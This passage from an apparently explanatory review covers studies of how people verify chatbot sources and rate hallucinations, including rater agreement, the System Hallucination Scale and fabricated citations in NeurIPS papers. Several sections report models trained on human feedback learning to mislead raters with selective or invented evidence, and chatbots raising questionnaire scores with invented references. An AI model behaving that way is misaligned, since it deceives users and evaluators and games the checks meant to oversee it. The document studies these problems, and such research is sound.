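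The human results on such a test measure search skill under favourable conditions, since every passage has an answer and searchers who have found nothing know to keep looking. Someone checking a fabricated reference has nothing to find, and must decide at some point that the reference doesn't exist. People who do well on the test might still give up too early on genuine references, or waste hours looking for fabricated ones.

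### Can a better interface make people check?

If effort is the main obstacle, designers could make sources easier to inspect. The experiment by He and Liu suggests that layout affects how people inspect them. Participants hovered over sources an average of 26.7 times when the details appeared below each answer and 24.0 times when they appeared in a sidebar, but only 3.8 times with a collapsed list and 5.2 times with small pop-up cards. However, the collapsed list, which hid the most, got the most clicks (0.85 per person), and the pop-up cards got the fewest (0.32).

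Some of the extra hovering was probably accidental, because a mouse is more likely to cross a large card that is always on the screen. The low number of clicks on the pop-up cards could mean that people had seen enough in the preview. A title and a short extract may be enough to show that a page is about something else, but they rarely show whether it supports a particular claim.

*Seeing to Think?* (He and Liu, 2026) followed this up with 372 people, who had to cite at least four sources in their essays. The pop-up cards made it easy to check sources during the task. But when answers contained many citations, people with the sidebar wrote essays that an automated assessment scored higher for critical thinking. Neither experiment included false sources, so we don't know whether any of the layouts would help people catch one.

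*When Should I Trust This?* tested other designs in a much larger experiment, with 5,151 US adults. Each participant saw a screenshot of a chatbot's answer about gardening, mathematics or medicine. Some saw source icons or a confidence level, such as "85%", below the answer. Participants rated the answer's accuracy and their trust in the chatbot, then learned whether the answer was right and rated the chatbot again. They couldn't open anything in the screenshot, so this experiment can't show whether the designs change how people check sources either.

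The designs had small effects on the first ratings and none on the later ratings of trust. Participants rated the accuracy of wrong answers at 3.63 out of 5 and correct answers at 3.78, even though one of the wrong answers recommended several times the normal dose of a blood pressure drug. They might have reacted differently to the source icons if they could have followed a link.

Interviews with eight chatbot users in the same study suggest that showing a confidence level could increase checking for some people and reduce it for others. One participant said that it would help them decide how much research to do, so a low figure might prompt a check. Another took high confidence to mean that the chatbot had already checked the answer: "you double-checked, you verified. So I wouldn't need to do that".

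Participants also wanted to see the passage that supported each claim, to save them from having to find it. That could make the last step of a check much quicker, as long as the software copies the passage directly from the source. If a language model writes the passage, the reader may get an invented quote attributed to a real paper, like the ones the Sydney lecturer had to track down by hand.

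## Rating accuracy with and without the evidence at hand

People open few of the sources that chatbots cite, so ordinary use reveals little about how much reading them would help. Some researchers have therefore put the evidence on the screen next to the claim for some people and compared them with people who didn't have it.

### Claims shown with the calculation behind them

*Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* reports two such experiments, each with 90 participants whose jobs involved data analysis. They rated ten statements about visits to an online shop from −3 (very inaccurate) to +3 (very accurate). A third saw only the statements, and a third also saw the computer code behind them and its output. The rest saw the statements with a "citation", which opened a panel listing the steps of the analysis and their results. These citations pointed to a calculation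 instead of a publication, but the task was still to compare a claim with its basis.

In the first experiment, all ten statements were correct. In the second, four contained the kind of errors that models make. In one, the United States had over 2,000 times as many sessions as Colombia, when the true figure was 1,844 times. Another gave a percentage for customers aged 45 to 70 that covered customers of all ages.

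| Average rating | Statement only | With code | With citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, correct statements | 0.93 | 2.44 | 2.55 |
| Second experiment, correct statements | 1.11 | 2.40 | 2.79 |
| Second experiment, incorrect statements | 1.63 | 0.03 | −2.17 |

In both experiments, people rated correct statements significantly higher when the statements came with code or a citation, with no significant difference between the two. For incorrect statements, ratings differed significantly between all three groups (code, citation and neither).

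The red marking probably explains much of the −2.17 figure. In the citation group, each false claim appeared in red, and so did the number or step in the panel that conflicted with it, so participants could have given the right rating without comparing the two. The red marks were also never wrong, unlike those of a real checking tool. To separate the effect of the marks from that of the panel, researchers would need one group that saw the panel without red marks and another that saw red marks without the panel.

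The code group provides fairer evidence, because nothing pointed out the errors to them. People who saw only the statements rated incorrect ones about half a point higher than correct ones, while people who also saw the code rated correct ones 2.37 points higher. The code group did this even though 16 of its 30 members had little or no coding experience, perhaps because they could read the comments and printed results. But their average rating for incorrect statements was 0.03, almost exactly the middle of the scale, so many of them must have missed errors that were in front of them. One participant found the insights accurate because they "mostly matched the code outputs and calculations".

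### When a model interprets the evidence

A chatbot can summarise sources faster than a person can read them. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, tested whether such a summary is as useful as the sources themselves. They asked 80 people to judge whether claims were true or false. Half the claims were true, and all came from a collection that people had written from Wikipedia to fool others.

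Each person judged 20 claims, with one of five kinds of help:

- nothing but the claim
- ten passages that a search program had found in Wikipedia
- a short explanation by ChatGPT, based on the same passages, of why the claim was true or false
- the passages and the explanation together
- two ChatGPT explanations, one arguing that the claim was true and the other that it was false.

ChatGPT's single explanation gave the right verdict on 78% of the claims. The table shows how often people judged correctly when ChatGPT was right and when it was wrong. The overall figures in the last two rows are calculated from the other columns.

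| Help | All claims | ChatGPT right | ChatGPT wrong | Minutes per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59% | 61% | 49% | not given |
| Passages | 73% | 79% | 54% | 2.5 |
| Explanation | 74% | 87% | 35% | 1.0 |
| Passages and explanation | about 77% | 87% | 43% | 2.7 |
| Explanations for both sides | about 69% | 73% | 56% | not given |

When the explanation was wrong, people who read it did worse than people with no help. Readers accepted 65% of the wrong verdicts and rejected 13% of the right ones, which gives a d' of about 0.7 for telling wrong explanations from right ones, close to the estimate for students who used the polite chatbot in the quiz by Pak and colleagues. They also spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones, so they don't seem to have noticed which ones needed more thought.

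Participants often said that an explanation convinced them because it quoted the passages, even when the quotes or the reasoning were wrong. One false claim was that Joe Torre ranked third in baseball history, with 2,326 wins as a manager. When asked to argue both sides, ChatGPT wrote in one explanation that Torre ranked third "according to the evidence from Wikipedia", and in the other that he ranked fifth, which was correct. It cited the same evidence in both explanations.

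The passages were safer, but they didn't help much with the claims that ChatGPT got wrong. Accuracy on those claims was 54%, barely better than chance. Some of them were probably hard, and the ten passages returned by the search contained all the sentences needed to settle a claim only 81.5% of the time.

Si and colleagues conclude that reading the passages is still more reliable, but this depends on how often the model is right. If accuracy within each column stayed the same, people who read explanations would be more accurate on average than people who read passages whenever the model was right more than about 70% of the time. The experiment used ChatGPT with GPT-3.5, and current models are much better. With a model that was right 95% of the time, people would score about 84% with explanations and 78% with passages. Reading the explanations would also be faster. A better model would make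 fewer errors, but people would still accept about two thirds of them.

### When raters can also search for themselves

Supplied evidence helps less when people can look for their own. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked people recruited online to judge sentences that Google's Gemini model had written in answer to users. Everyone could search the web. Some also saw output from an AI fact-checker, which searched for evidence, picked out quotations, reasoned about them and gave a verdict with a confidence level. Different groups saw different parts of this output.

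The main comparison used 280 sentences on which the fact-checker was least confident. Its verdicts on these were right only about 60% of the time. People without its help were right 69.3% of the time, and people who saw its search results and quotations were right 73.3% of the time. None of the other combinations produced a significant improvement.

Quotations raised people's accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% on sentences where the fact-checker's hidden verdict was right. Where the verdict was wrong, accuracy was 64.0% with quotations and 61.5% without, which is not a significant difference. When people also saw the reasoning and the verdict, their accuracy rose to 86% where the verdict was right, but fell significantly below that of unaided raters where it was wrong. Si and colleagues found the same pattern. Seeing a verdict makes people more likely to agree with it, whether or not it is correct,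 whereas quotations alone let them judge for themselves.

Jain and colleagues later returned to the same pool of raters, who had practised by then. Unaided accuracy on the full set of 1,918 sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. The small benefit of quotations on the difficult sentences was no longer significant, and the full output, with its verdict and confidence level, made people less accurate. Jain and colleagues attribute the rise in unaided accuracy to practice. Raters may also have made more effort, as they completed only 13 sentences an hour in this round, compared with about 25 in the first, averaged over aided and unaided groups.

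In the study by Si and colleagues, people who saw passages were 14 percentage points more accurate than people who saw only the claim. Here, raters could already look for evidence themselves, and quotations raised their accuracy by four points at first and later not at all. The tasks differ too much for an exact comparison, but evidence probably helps most when people would otherwise have none. Most chatbot users could search but few do, so they are probably closer to the people who saw only the claim.

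Jain and colleagues measured accuracy in this experiment by comparing each rating with a label from other human raters whom they considered high quality, so a rater's score measures agreement with those raters. The researchers also counted "unsupported" and "disputed" as "inaccurate", although a sentence can lack support and still be true.

### Supported and true are different judgements

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) sets out a standard, called "attributable to identified sources", for judging whether a source supports a statement. The rater receives a statement and a particular source, and first decides whether the statement is clear enough to understand in its context. If it is, the rater decides whether one could fairly say, "According to this source, ...", followed by the statement. The rater doesn't have to decide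 whether the source is right.

Suppose a web page contains the false claim that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon. If a chatbot repeats the claim and cites the page, its statement is attributable but false. If it cites the same page for the statement that Paris is the capital of France, the statement is true but not attributable to the page, so the citation is unsupported.

Attribution is easier to judge than truth because the rater only has to compare the answer with the source it cites. Liu and colleagues asked their annotators for this kind of judgement in their study of AI search engines. It works well for detecting unsupported citations, and a fabricated reference would fail immediately because there is no source to read. But a high attribution score doesn't mean an answer is accurate. A model could get a perfect score by faithfully repeating bad sources, or by citing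 one outlying study and ignoring twenty that contradict it.

Confusing support with truth can also make good answers look bad. Norman and colleagues used automatic measures to compare the physician who cited "med school" with GPT-3.5. For references to factual grounds, the physician's answers scored 0 and the model's scored 1.78. The physician also did considerably worse on the combined hallucination score, mainly because the physician's answers contained more claims. Norman and colleagues consider this result obviously wrong and blame the measures. Human raters might avoid this mistake, but they could make it if told to treat every unsourced claim as a hallucination.

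### Do raters agree when they have the answers?

Most annotation studies don't test raters against a known truth. They have two people label the same items, and report how often the labels match. The usual measure is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that would occur by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa's correction for chance agreement matters most when one label is much more common than the other. If two raters each picked labels at random and called 95% of answers accurate, they would agree 90.5% of the time, but their kappa would be 0. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1.

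Agreement can be very high when raters have the correct answers in front of them. For *HalluScore*, Alansari and Luqman (2026) collected 827 Arabic questions that tend to make models hallucinate, and gave each a verified answer and a link to a reliable source. Annotators labelled the answers of 17 models by comparing them with this material. *Halluscoring 2026* (Alansari, Bouchekif and colleagues, 2026), which describes a competition for automatic hallucination detectors that used these data, reports that two annotators reached kappas between 0.94 and 0.98, depending on the model. For a related dataset, HalluTruthQA, kappa was 0.92 for whether an answer was hallucinated, but 0.80 for the most detailed classification of the type of hallucination.

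One question in the competition was what year the Syrian poet Nizar Qabbani graduated from Cairo University. A model replied "In the year 1945", and the annotators labelled this a hallucination because Qabbani graduated from the University of Damascus. The year was right, so a rater who only looked up the date would probably have accepted the answer, whereas a rater with the verified answer could see that the question named the wrong university.

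The evidence can't be credited with all of this agreement, though, because nobody had the same annotators label the answers without it. The task was also unusually clear-cut. Alansari and Luqman had removed ambiguous questions, matters of opinion and questions on which reliable sources disagreed, and had told the models to answer briefly. Written rules settled many borderline cases. For example, an incorrect answer that expressed uncertainty counted as an error but not as a hallucination. Raters who check whether a 3,000-word report represents its sources fairly would have much more to disagree about.

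### Why agreement doesn't establish accuracy

Two raters can agree because both are right or because both make the same mistake, and either can produce a high kappa. Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) provide a well-documented example in *Wrong with Confidence*. They gave five models factual questions, each in a complete version and a version missing a crucial detail. One question asked which tribe Geronimo led, and its incomplete version asked only which tribe "this chief" belonged to.

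Two raters scored the replies against an answer key, and both scored the same 120 of the factual ones. They agreed on 92.5% of these. Chance agreement was about 49%, so

κ = (0.925 − 0.49) / (1 − 0.49) ≈ 0.85

which most researchers would consider very good. But the scoring rules said that a reply which only asked for the missing information should count as an abstention. The shared set contained 19 such replies, and both raters had marked every one of them as incorrect. They agreed on 111 of the 120 replies, so at most 92 of those shared labels, or 77% of the set, could have been right.

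Sadi and colleagues found the problem only when they used an AI system to help compare the labels with the rules. They changed 247 of the 1,420 labels. Without this correction, the apparent error rate on incomplete questions could have been as high as 68%, rather than the 52% they report, because sensible requests for clarification would have counted as wrong answers.

Raters can also agree more without becoming more accurate. When the same two people coded how uncertain each reply sounded, their kappa was at first only 0.498. After they reread the definitions and scored the replies again, it rose to 1.0. They had learned to apply the same rule, but kappa doesn't measure whether the rule was a good one.

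Giving both raters the same evidence may make shared errors more likely. If a reference answer is out of date, two careful raters will mark the same correct replies as hallucinations, and their agreement (kappa) will be high. High agreement is therefore a useful check on whether the instructions were clear and the raters careful, but to establish criterion validity, researchers also have to compare a sample of the ratings with independent evidence, such as a new search by a domain expert who hasn't seen the reference answers.

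### Confident wording and hurried raters

Raters who don't have the answers must rely on other cues, most obviously how confident a text sounds. In an experiment now mainly of historical interest, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked language models to write more or less assertively, then had crowdworkers mark the errors (*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*). Assertive wording distorted the number of factual errors the crowdworkers reported, making texts seem more accurate than they were. The researchers also found that overall preference scores gave too little weight to factual accuracy.

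Raters still have little reason to rely on tone when judging newer models' answers. In the study by Sadi and colleagues, 75.3% of wrong answers contained no expression of doubt, such as "I think" or "might". Answers with such a phrase were wrong more often than answers without one (64% against 40%). But hedging distinguished wrong answers from right ones with an AUC of only 0.56 (a d' of about 0.2), so a rater who used nothing else would do barely better than chance. These error rates are high because the questions were hard and half of them were missing a detail, but a warning in the wording would be most useful for such questions.

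Too little time can have a similar effect to too little evidence. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is a standard way of training chatbots. People rate the chatbot's answers, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and the chatbot is trained to produce answers that the second model scores highly. The chatbot therefore learns to produce what raters approve of, which isn't always true.

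Wen and colleagues gave people three to ten minutes to judge each answer, which was either a computer program or a response to a question about a long reading passage. After the training, the models were better at persuading the raters but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that raters approved rose by 24.1 percentage points for the reading questions and 18.3 points for the programs. Some of the trained models used selective or invented evidence to defend wrong answers about a passage.

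These models are also old, and developers have since changed their training methods, so the figures don't describe current chatbots. The more recent experiment by Jain and colleagues suggests that people are still easy to sway, since a displayed verdict misled them despite an on-screen warning that it could be wrong. But Jain and colleagues didn't train a model on the raters' judgements, so their experiment can't show whether the whole process that Wen and colleagues described still occurs.

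### How rater errors affect training

A little algebra shows why training might favour persuasion. Let p be the share of a model's answers that are right, a the share of right answers that raters approve, and w the share of wrong answers that they approve. Then

approval = p × a + (1 − p) × w

A model can raise its approval rate by being right more often or by making its wrong answers more convincing. In the study by Si and colleagues, ChatGPT's explanations were right 78% of the time (p), and raters approved 87% of the right ones (a) and 65% of the wrong ones (w), for an overall approval rate of 82.2%. If the model were right 88% of the time, approval would rise to 84.4%. Approval would rise just as much if accuracy stayed the same but raters approved 75% of the wrong explanations. Training on these ratings would reward both changes equally, and learning to sound convincing may well be easier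 than learning more facts.

Suppose the raters had good evidence and approved only 20% of wrong answers. The same gain in accuracy would raise approval by 6.7 points, while a 10-point increase in w would still raise it by only 2.2 points. Better raters increase a model's reward for being right, which makes the remaining reward for persuasion relatively smaller.

This is partly why two early systems gave sources with their answers. OpenAI's WebGPT (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) was a version of GPT-3 that searched the web and collected references as it went, partly so that raters would not have to research every answer themselves. DeepMind's GopherCite also supplied exact quotations. In *Teaching Language Models to Support Answers with Verified Quotes*, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) report that raters found its answers plausible and supported for 80% of one set of factual questions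 and 67% of a set of more open ones.

Both teams saw the weakness of this approach. Nakano and colleagues warned that a sufficiently capable model might choose the sources that raters would find most convincing, even if those sources did not reflect the evidence fairly. Menick and colleagues tested GopherCite on questions that invite common misconceptions and found that it could support a false claim with a genuine quotation. A system can guarantee that a quotation matches a page word for word, but not that the page is correct or that the preceding passage doesn't contradict the quotation.

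In the later experiments, genuine quotations did more good than harm when people saw them without a verdict. Jain and colleagues guaranteed that their quotations were exact, but warned raters that the evidence might still be untrustworthy, insufficient or irrelevant. However, their fact-checker had not learned to choose quotations that would win raters' approval. A model trained on raters' judgements might learn to choose more misleading quotations, as the WebGPT team feared.

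Developers can also reduce the effect of rater error by using people only where they are more accurate than a machine. Jain and colleagues accepted the AI fact-checker's verdict when its confidence was above 62% and otherwise used the majority vote of several people who had seen its quotations. This method was right for 91.3% of the sentences, compared with 87.7% for the fact-checker alone and 80.6% for a majority of unaided people. In the later round, it reached 90.3% with unaided raters. Developers using this method would have to keep testing which kind of help, if any, still made the raters more accurate.

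## Questionnaires that ask users how much a model hallucinates

To measure how accurate a model's answers are, researchers need people with the knowledge and time to check them. A questionnaire takes much less work because it only asks users for their impression of a conversation. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)*, by Müller, Steiger and colleagues (2026), presents one that takes about four minutes. They modelled it on the System Usability Scale, a ten-item questionnaire from 1996 that designers use to learn whether people find a product easy to use.

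The new scale also has ten statements, in five pairs. Each pair has one statement favourable to the model and one unfavourable, and users say how strongly they agree with each. The table gives the original wording of the statements about sources and deceptiveness, except for the end of Q4, and paraphrases the rest.

| Dimension | Favourable statement | Unfavourable statement |
|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | Q1: The answer was reliable | Q2: The model often produced false or made-up information |
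| Source reliability | Q3: "It was easy to find and verify the sources of the presented information" | Q4: The model "often omitted sources or invented them", and the user found it hard to tell what was real |
| Logical coherence | Q5: The reasoning was logical and had facts behind it | Q6: Some steps in the reasoning were unfounded or illogical |
| Deceptiveness | Q7: "False or fabricated information was easy to recognize" | Q8: The model "presented false information in a confident and misleading manner" |
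| Responsiveness to guidance | Q9: The user could get more accurate answers by asking for them | Q10: The model ignored instructions and went on producing false information |

Each response counts from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree). If p is the response to the favourable statement and n the response to the unfavourable one, then

s = (p − n) / 4

c = (p + n) / 4

The dimension score s runs from −1 to +1, and a higher score is always a better rating of the model. A high score for deceptiveness therefore means that the user did not find the model deceptive. The overall score is the average of the five dimension scores.

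The number c is a check on consistency and doesn't affect the score. It is 0 if a user agrees with one statement exactly as much as they disagree with the other. Müller and colleagues treat values above 0.25 or below −0.25 as a possible sign that the user was unsure or misunderstood the wording.

### How invented sources can earn a better score than none

Suppose two people ask different chatbots for evidence on the same subject. One gets a fluent answer with several fabricated references, doesn't look them up, and is impressed. The other gets an accurate answer with no sources at all. They might respond to the source statements like this:

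| User | Q3 | Q4 | s | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taken in by fabricated references | +1 | −2 | +0.75 | −0.25 |
| Received no sources | −2 | +1 | −0.75 | −0.25 |

Both users responded honestly, but the chatbot that invented its sources scores much better. Both users also pass the consistency check, because c is the same for each and just within the limit. If they responded identically to everything else, the overall scores would differ by 0.3, or 15 points on the 0–100 version of the scale. That could move a chatbot from the "elevated hallucination risk" band to the "moderate reliability" band.

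A user who looked up the references and found nothing would answer the questionnaire very differently, and the score would then be fair. The source score therefore depends on how many users check the references, and few seem to, judging by the click logs.

The wording of Q4 adds to the problem because it combines several questions in one statement, although 41 of the 47 experimenters who gave people the questionnaire said that participants had understood the statements. Anybody can see that an answer has no sources, but users usually have to look sources up to tell that they are invented. A user who spotted an invented source immediately would agree with the first half of the statement and disagree with the second.

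Q7 has a different flaw, because it asks about false information that the user may never have noticed. Müller and colleagues acknowledge the general difficulty: "A rater who cannot detect an error cannot report it." Someone who caught three errors and missed ten could sincerely say that errors were easy to recognise, since they know about only three. There is no sensible answer for a user who noticed none.

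Some users are aware of this limit. In the survey by Ryser and colleagues, 68% of participants said they had experienced hallucinations, 18% said they hadn't and 14% were unsure. One unsure participant wrote, "I haven't noticed them, but I can't rule out being affected", a response the scale can't record.

### What 193 users reported

Müller and colleagues tested the scale with 193 German- or English-speaking adults who did not work in AI and who completed 386 evaluations in total. Participants wrote their own prompts, which included both factual questions with checkable answers and trick questions meant to provoke hallucinations. They could ask about subjects they knew well, which gave them a better chance of noticing subtle errors. But participants therefore rated different answers, and the researchers combined results from several chatbots.

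| Dimension | Mean score (standard deviation) | Correlation between the paired statements |
|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | 0.34 (0.41) | 0.79 |
| Source reliability | 0.18 (0.44) | 0.71 |
| Logical coherence | 0.31 (0.39) | 0.74 |
| Deceptiveness | 0.09 (0.46) | 0.65 |
| Responsiveness to guidance | 0.29 (0.42) | 0.68 |

The correlations in the last column account for the opposite wording, so a high value means people usually agreed with one statement and disagreed with the other.

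In 34.3% of evaluations, participants agreed that the model had omitted or invented sources. They agreed in 43.8% that it had presented false information confidently and misleadingly, but in only 22.8% that it had often produced false information. Müller and colleagues conclude that users saw the chatbots as moderately accurate but hard to check, and struggled to tell from the presentation when an answer was wrong.

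This is a fair summary of what people thought, but it doesn't show that they were right. Accuracy would also get the highest score if the chatbots made many errors and users missed most of them. The 34.3% also isn't a rate of fabricated references, because some of these participants may have received no sources and others may have missed invented ones. Müller and colleagues say that the study doesn't show how often the chatbots fabricated sources.

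Participants were least consistent about deceptiveness, for which c was within the limit in 61.0% of evaluations, compared with 74.3% for logical coherence. Müller and colleagues take this to mean that users find it especially hard to judge whether they could recognise a confident falsehood. That is plausible, but the two statements aren't really opposites. A chatbot can confidently present false information that most people would easily recognise as false, such as that Napoleon won the Battle of Waterloo. A user who strongly agreed with both statements would have a c of 1 without being confused.

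The limit is also lenient. Of the 25 possible combinations of responses to a pair, 13 fall within it, so someone who picked both responses at random would pass 52% of the time. The 61% is only nine percentage points higher, which isn't very reassuring.

### Why ratings of accuracy and sources go together

People who gave the sources a good score usually also gave accuracy a good score, with a correlation of 0.72. This doesn't show that either score is correct, so it isn't evidence that verifiable sources help people to judge accuracy.

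One possible explanation is that some of the chatbots really were better at both. Participants may also have taken links as a sign of accuracy, as people seemed to do even with random links in the experiment by Ding and colleagues. Or they may have formed a general impression of the chatbot that influenced all ten responses.

Hosking and colleagues found signs of such a general impression among crowdworkers. The researchers sometimes showed workers an answer that the model had written for an unrelated request. The workers correctly marked it as irrelevant, but they also reported more factual errors in it, even though they were instructed to judge factual accuracy independently of the request. They seem to have assumed that an answer that was bad in one way was bad in other ways too.

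Participants in the study by Müller and colleagues may have distinguished accuracy from sources even less than the correlation of 0.72 suggests. Scores based on only two statements are noisy, and noise weakens correlations. The usual correction, which uses the correlation between the two statements in each pair, raises 0.72 to about 0.84.

A general impression would also produce a high Cronbach's alpha, the standard measure of whether the items of a questionnaire go together. If the average correlation between the ten items is r, then alpha is approximately

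α = 10r / (1 + 9r)

Müller and colleagues report an alpha of 0.87, which psychologists consider good and which implies an average correlation of about 0.40 between items. But users' responses could be just as consistent if the same confident-sounding chatbot had misled all of them.

Müller and colleagues didn't record which answers were true or which references existed, so their study can't show that verifiable sources make ratings more accurate. Researchers would need that information to compare the size of people's errors when sources are easy to verify and when they are hard to verify, as in the experiments that showed evidence beside the claims to only some participants.

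Müller and colleagues now state this limitation prominently. In the first version of their paper, they claimed construct validity and even "incremental predictive validity beyond established instruments". In the revised version, from the end of October 2026, they say that criterion validity is not established and that the scale is not a detector of hallucinations. They report the same correlations and alpha in both versions, although they gave the sample size as 210 in the first, so the exact figures deserve some caution.

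### A validation study that nobody has run

The revised paper sets out how researchers could test the scale. They would record at least 200 conversations and have each user fill in the questionnaire. Experts would break the chatbot's answers into individual claims and count how many were true, a measure called factual precision. Other annotators would check whether the citations supported the claims, and software would estimate how uncertain the model was.

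Müller and colleagues make three predictions:

- The overall score will correlate with factual precision at 0.40 or more.
- The source score will track the share of supported citations better than any of the other four scores do.
- Users will overrate chatbots that present their errors confidently.

They say that if the scale's correlation with factual precision is below 0.20, it doesn't measure what its name implies, and they should rename or restructure it.

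It is unusual and welcome for researchers to say in advance what would prove them wrong, but 0.20 is a low bar. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one measure that the other accounts for, so a correlation of 0.20 accounts for 4% and one of 0.40 for 16%. If both measures follow a roughly normal distribution, the chance that the higher-rated of two conversations is really the more accurate one is

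1/2 + arcsin(r) / π

with the arcsine in radians. This comes to 56% for a correlation of 0.20 and 63% for 0.40, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

A scale this weak could still be useful for comparing chatbots if many people rated each one, since individual mistakes tend to average out. Mistakes that raters share remain in the average, so if nearly everyone believes a chatbot's invented references are real, its score will be too high however many people fill in the questionnaire.

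The proposed sample of 200 conversations is also rather small for such a threshold. An observed correlation of exactly 0.20 would have a 95% confidence interval from about 0.06 to 0.33, so a result just above or below the threshold would be weak evidence of whether the true correlation meets it.

The prediction about the source score matters most for fabricated references. If users mistake them for real ones, as in the worked example, the source score will be high even where few citations have support, and the prediction should fail.

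To test the prediction about confident errors, Müller and colleagues plan to take the part of the overall score that factual precision doesn't explain and see whether the deceptiveness score predicts it. But the deceptiveness score makes up a fifth of the overall score. The published correlations and standard deviations imply that the two correlate at about 0.78, so deceptiveness would probably predict the unexplained part even if users judged confident errors accurately. A better test would have independent coders read the transcripts and record how confidently the chatbot stated each error.

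No published study appears to have run this validation or used the scale for anything else, which isn't surprising only five weeks after the revised version came out.

Similar validation is feasible. *Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use* (2025) presents a 13-item questionnaire about users instead of models, covering habits such as verifying what a chatbot says. It was developed in six studies with 1,341 people. In the last study, participants also judged whether claims from a chatbot were true. Those with higher questionnaire scores checked more often and in more ways, and judged the claims more accurately. Nobody has yet produced this kind of evidence for the System Hallucination Scale.

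### How well perceived errors match real ones

The screenshot experiment from *When Should I Trust This?* gives some idea of what a validation might find. The difference between the accuracy ratings of right and wrong answers was small, corresponding to a correlation of about 0.08, well below the 0.20 threshold. The comparison is rough because each person rated a single answer and couldn't ask the chatbot anything.

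Confidence indicators affected those ratings about as much as the answers' actual accuracy did. Answers with a high-confidence indicator averaged 3.77 out of 5 for accuracy and those with a low-confidence indicator averaged 3.62, although the researchers had attached the indicators regardless of whether the answer was right.

Before the researchers revealed whether the answer was right, people's trust in the chatbot differed by less than a tenth of a standard deviation between right and wrong answers. Afterwards, it differed by 1.9 standard deviations, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.70. So people can express a low opinion of a false answer on a five-point scale once they know it is false.

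Perceived and actual error rates can move in opposite directions. Hosking and colleagues compared crowdworkers' reports with their own careful annotation of 300 examples for each type of error. When they told models to sound cautious and unsure, crowdworkers reported more factual errors than in ordinary answers, but the researchers found fewer. The cautious answers tended to be shorter, so they contained fewer claims that could be wrong. The models date from 2023, but the result is mainly about how readers judge answers.

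In *Style Over Substance* (2023), crowdworkers also had trouble spotting obvious errors. The study ranked answers using Elo ratings, a chess system that turns the results of head-to-head contests into scores. For accuracy, short correct answers scored 963 and short answers with several major factual errors scored 955. Under the standard formula, an 8-point gap means the correct answer would win about 51% of the time. Experts were better at identifying the errors, but not perfect.

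A smaller study compared the hallucinations people perceived with the actual ones. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, had 29 participants watch a simulated rescue worker, predict its next move and read explanations of its behaviour. They marked anything in the explanations that seemed false or illogical. Their marks had no significant relationship with the actual hallucinations, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that people "cannot reliably detect hallucinations".

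The study is too small to support such a firm conclusion. The odds that a participant marked an explanation were 1.62 times as high if it contained a real hallucination, but the published standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from about 0.26 to 10. Participants could have been good at spotting hallucinations, or they could have marked explanations with hallucinations less often than those without. In interviews, some participants said they had noticed that an explanation didn't fit the worker's strategy but still liked it at least as much as the alternative, because it could have been true of a different strategy. A helpfulness rating may therefore not reveal an error even when people notice it.

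People also tend to overrate their own understanding. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) compared how well people said they understood an AI system with how well they could predict its behaviour. When the explanations they read were fully correct, the correlations ranged from 0.28 to 0.43. When only 55% of the explanations were correct, the share of participants who said they understood the system fell from 59% to 37%, but their ability to predict its behaviour fell much more sharply. This suggests that a correlation of 0.40 is an ambitious target for a self-report even under good conditions, though the study didn't examine hallucination.

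The timing of the questions may also matter. The System Hallucination Scale covers a whole conversation and uses words such as "often", so users have to remember and combine what they noticed. In the 2026 experiment by Nahar and colleagues, participants rated 18 answers one at a time and then rated the chatbot as a whole on 13 items, including how reliable and trustworthy it was. They strongly disliked individual refusals to answer, but they gave a chatbot that refused up to four times much the same overall rating as one that never refused.

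Half of the chatbot's definite answers were false in every version, yet its average overall rating was 3.28 out of 5, slightly above the middle of the scale. Because the share of false answers didn't vary, the experiment doesn't show whether fewer errors would have improved the rating.

### The case for measuring perception anyway

Müller and colleagues argue that perceived reliability is worth measuring even though it may be wrong. Automatic tests usually give a model a fixed set of prompts and score the answers by experts' definitions of an error. These tests can't show whether ordinary users understand what went wrong or can steer the model back to an accurate answer, because that depends on the whole exchange. The experimenters reported that the questionnaire helped people explain why an answer felt unreliable.

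Müller and colleagues recommend giving the scale to at least 30 users alongside automatic tests and looking for disagreements between the two. If a chatbot does well on the automatic tests but gets a poor deceptiveness score, they would infer that it is accurate but that users find its remaining errors hard to catch. The remedy would then be a better interface, such as one that shows sources more clearly, rather than a more accurate model.

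This is a sensible use of the scale, but fabricated references are likely to produce the opposite disagreement. If users don't notice the invented sources, the chatbot will do badly on an automatic check of its references and well on the questionnaire. A developer who ran both would see the problem, but the questionnaire alone would show only that users were satisfied.

The risk grows if developers start to train models to score better. Müller and colleagues warn that a developer could tune a system to appear reliable instead of making it reliable. In the worked example, a chatbot could raise its source score from −0.75 to +0.75 by adding invented references that its users didn't check.

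## Fabricated references that passed scientific peer review

Before publishing a paper, a journal or conference usually asks several researchers in the same field to read it and recommend whether to accept it. These peer reviewers know the literature better than almost any other readers, and they review papers as part of their normal work rather than in an experiment. Fabricated references in published papers are therefore some evidence of how well experts notice them.

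An audit of published papers can't show what share of fabricated references reviewers catch, because it includes only the ones they missed. When reviewers caught a fabrication, the authors either removed it or never got the paper published.

### One hundred misses at NeurIPS

The 100 fabricated references that Ansari sorted by type all came from NeurIPS 2025, one of the most prestigious AI conferences, which accepted 5,290 of 21,575 submissions. Shmatko, Adam and colleagues report in *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers* that they ran GPTZero's citation checker on 4,841 of the accepted papers and found the fabrications in 53 of them. According to Ansari, three to five experts had reviewed each paper. Of the 53 papers, 49 had only one or two fabricated references, but one had 13.

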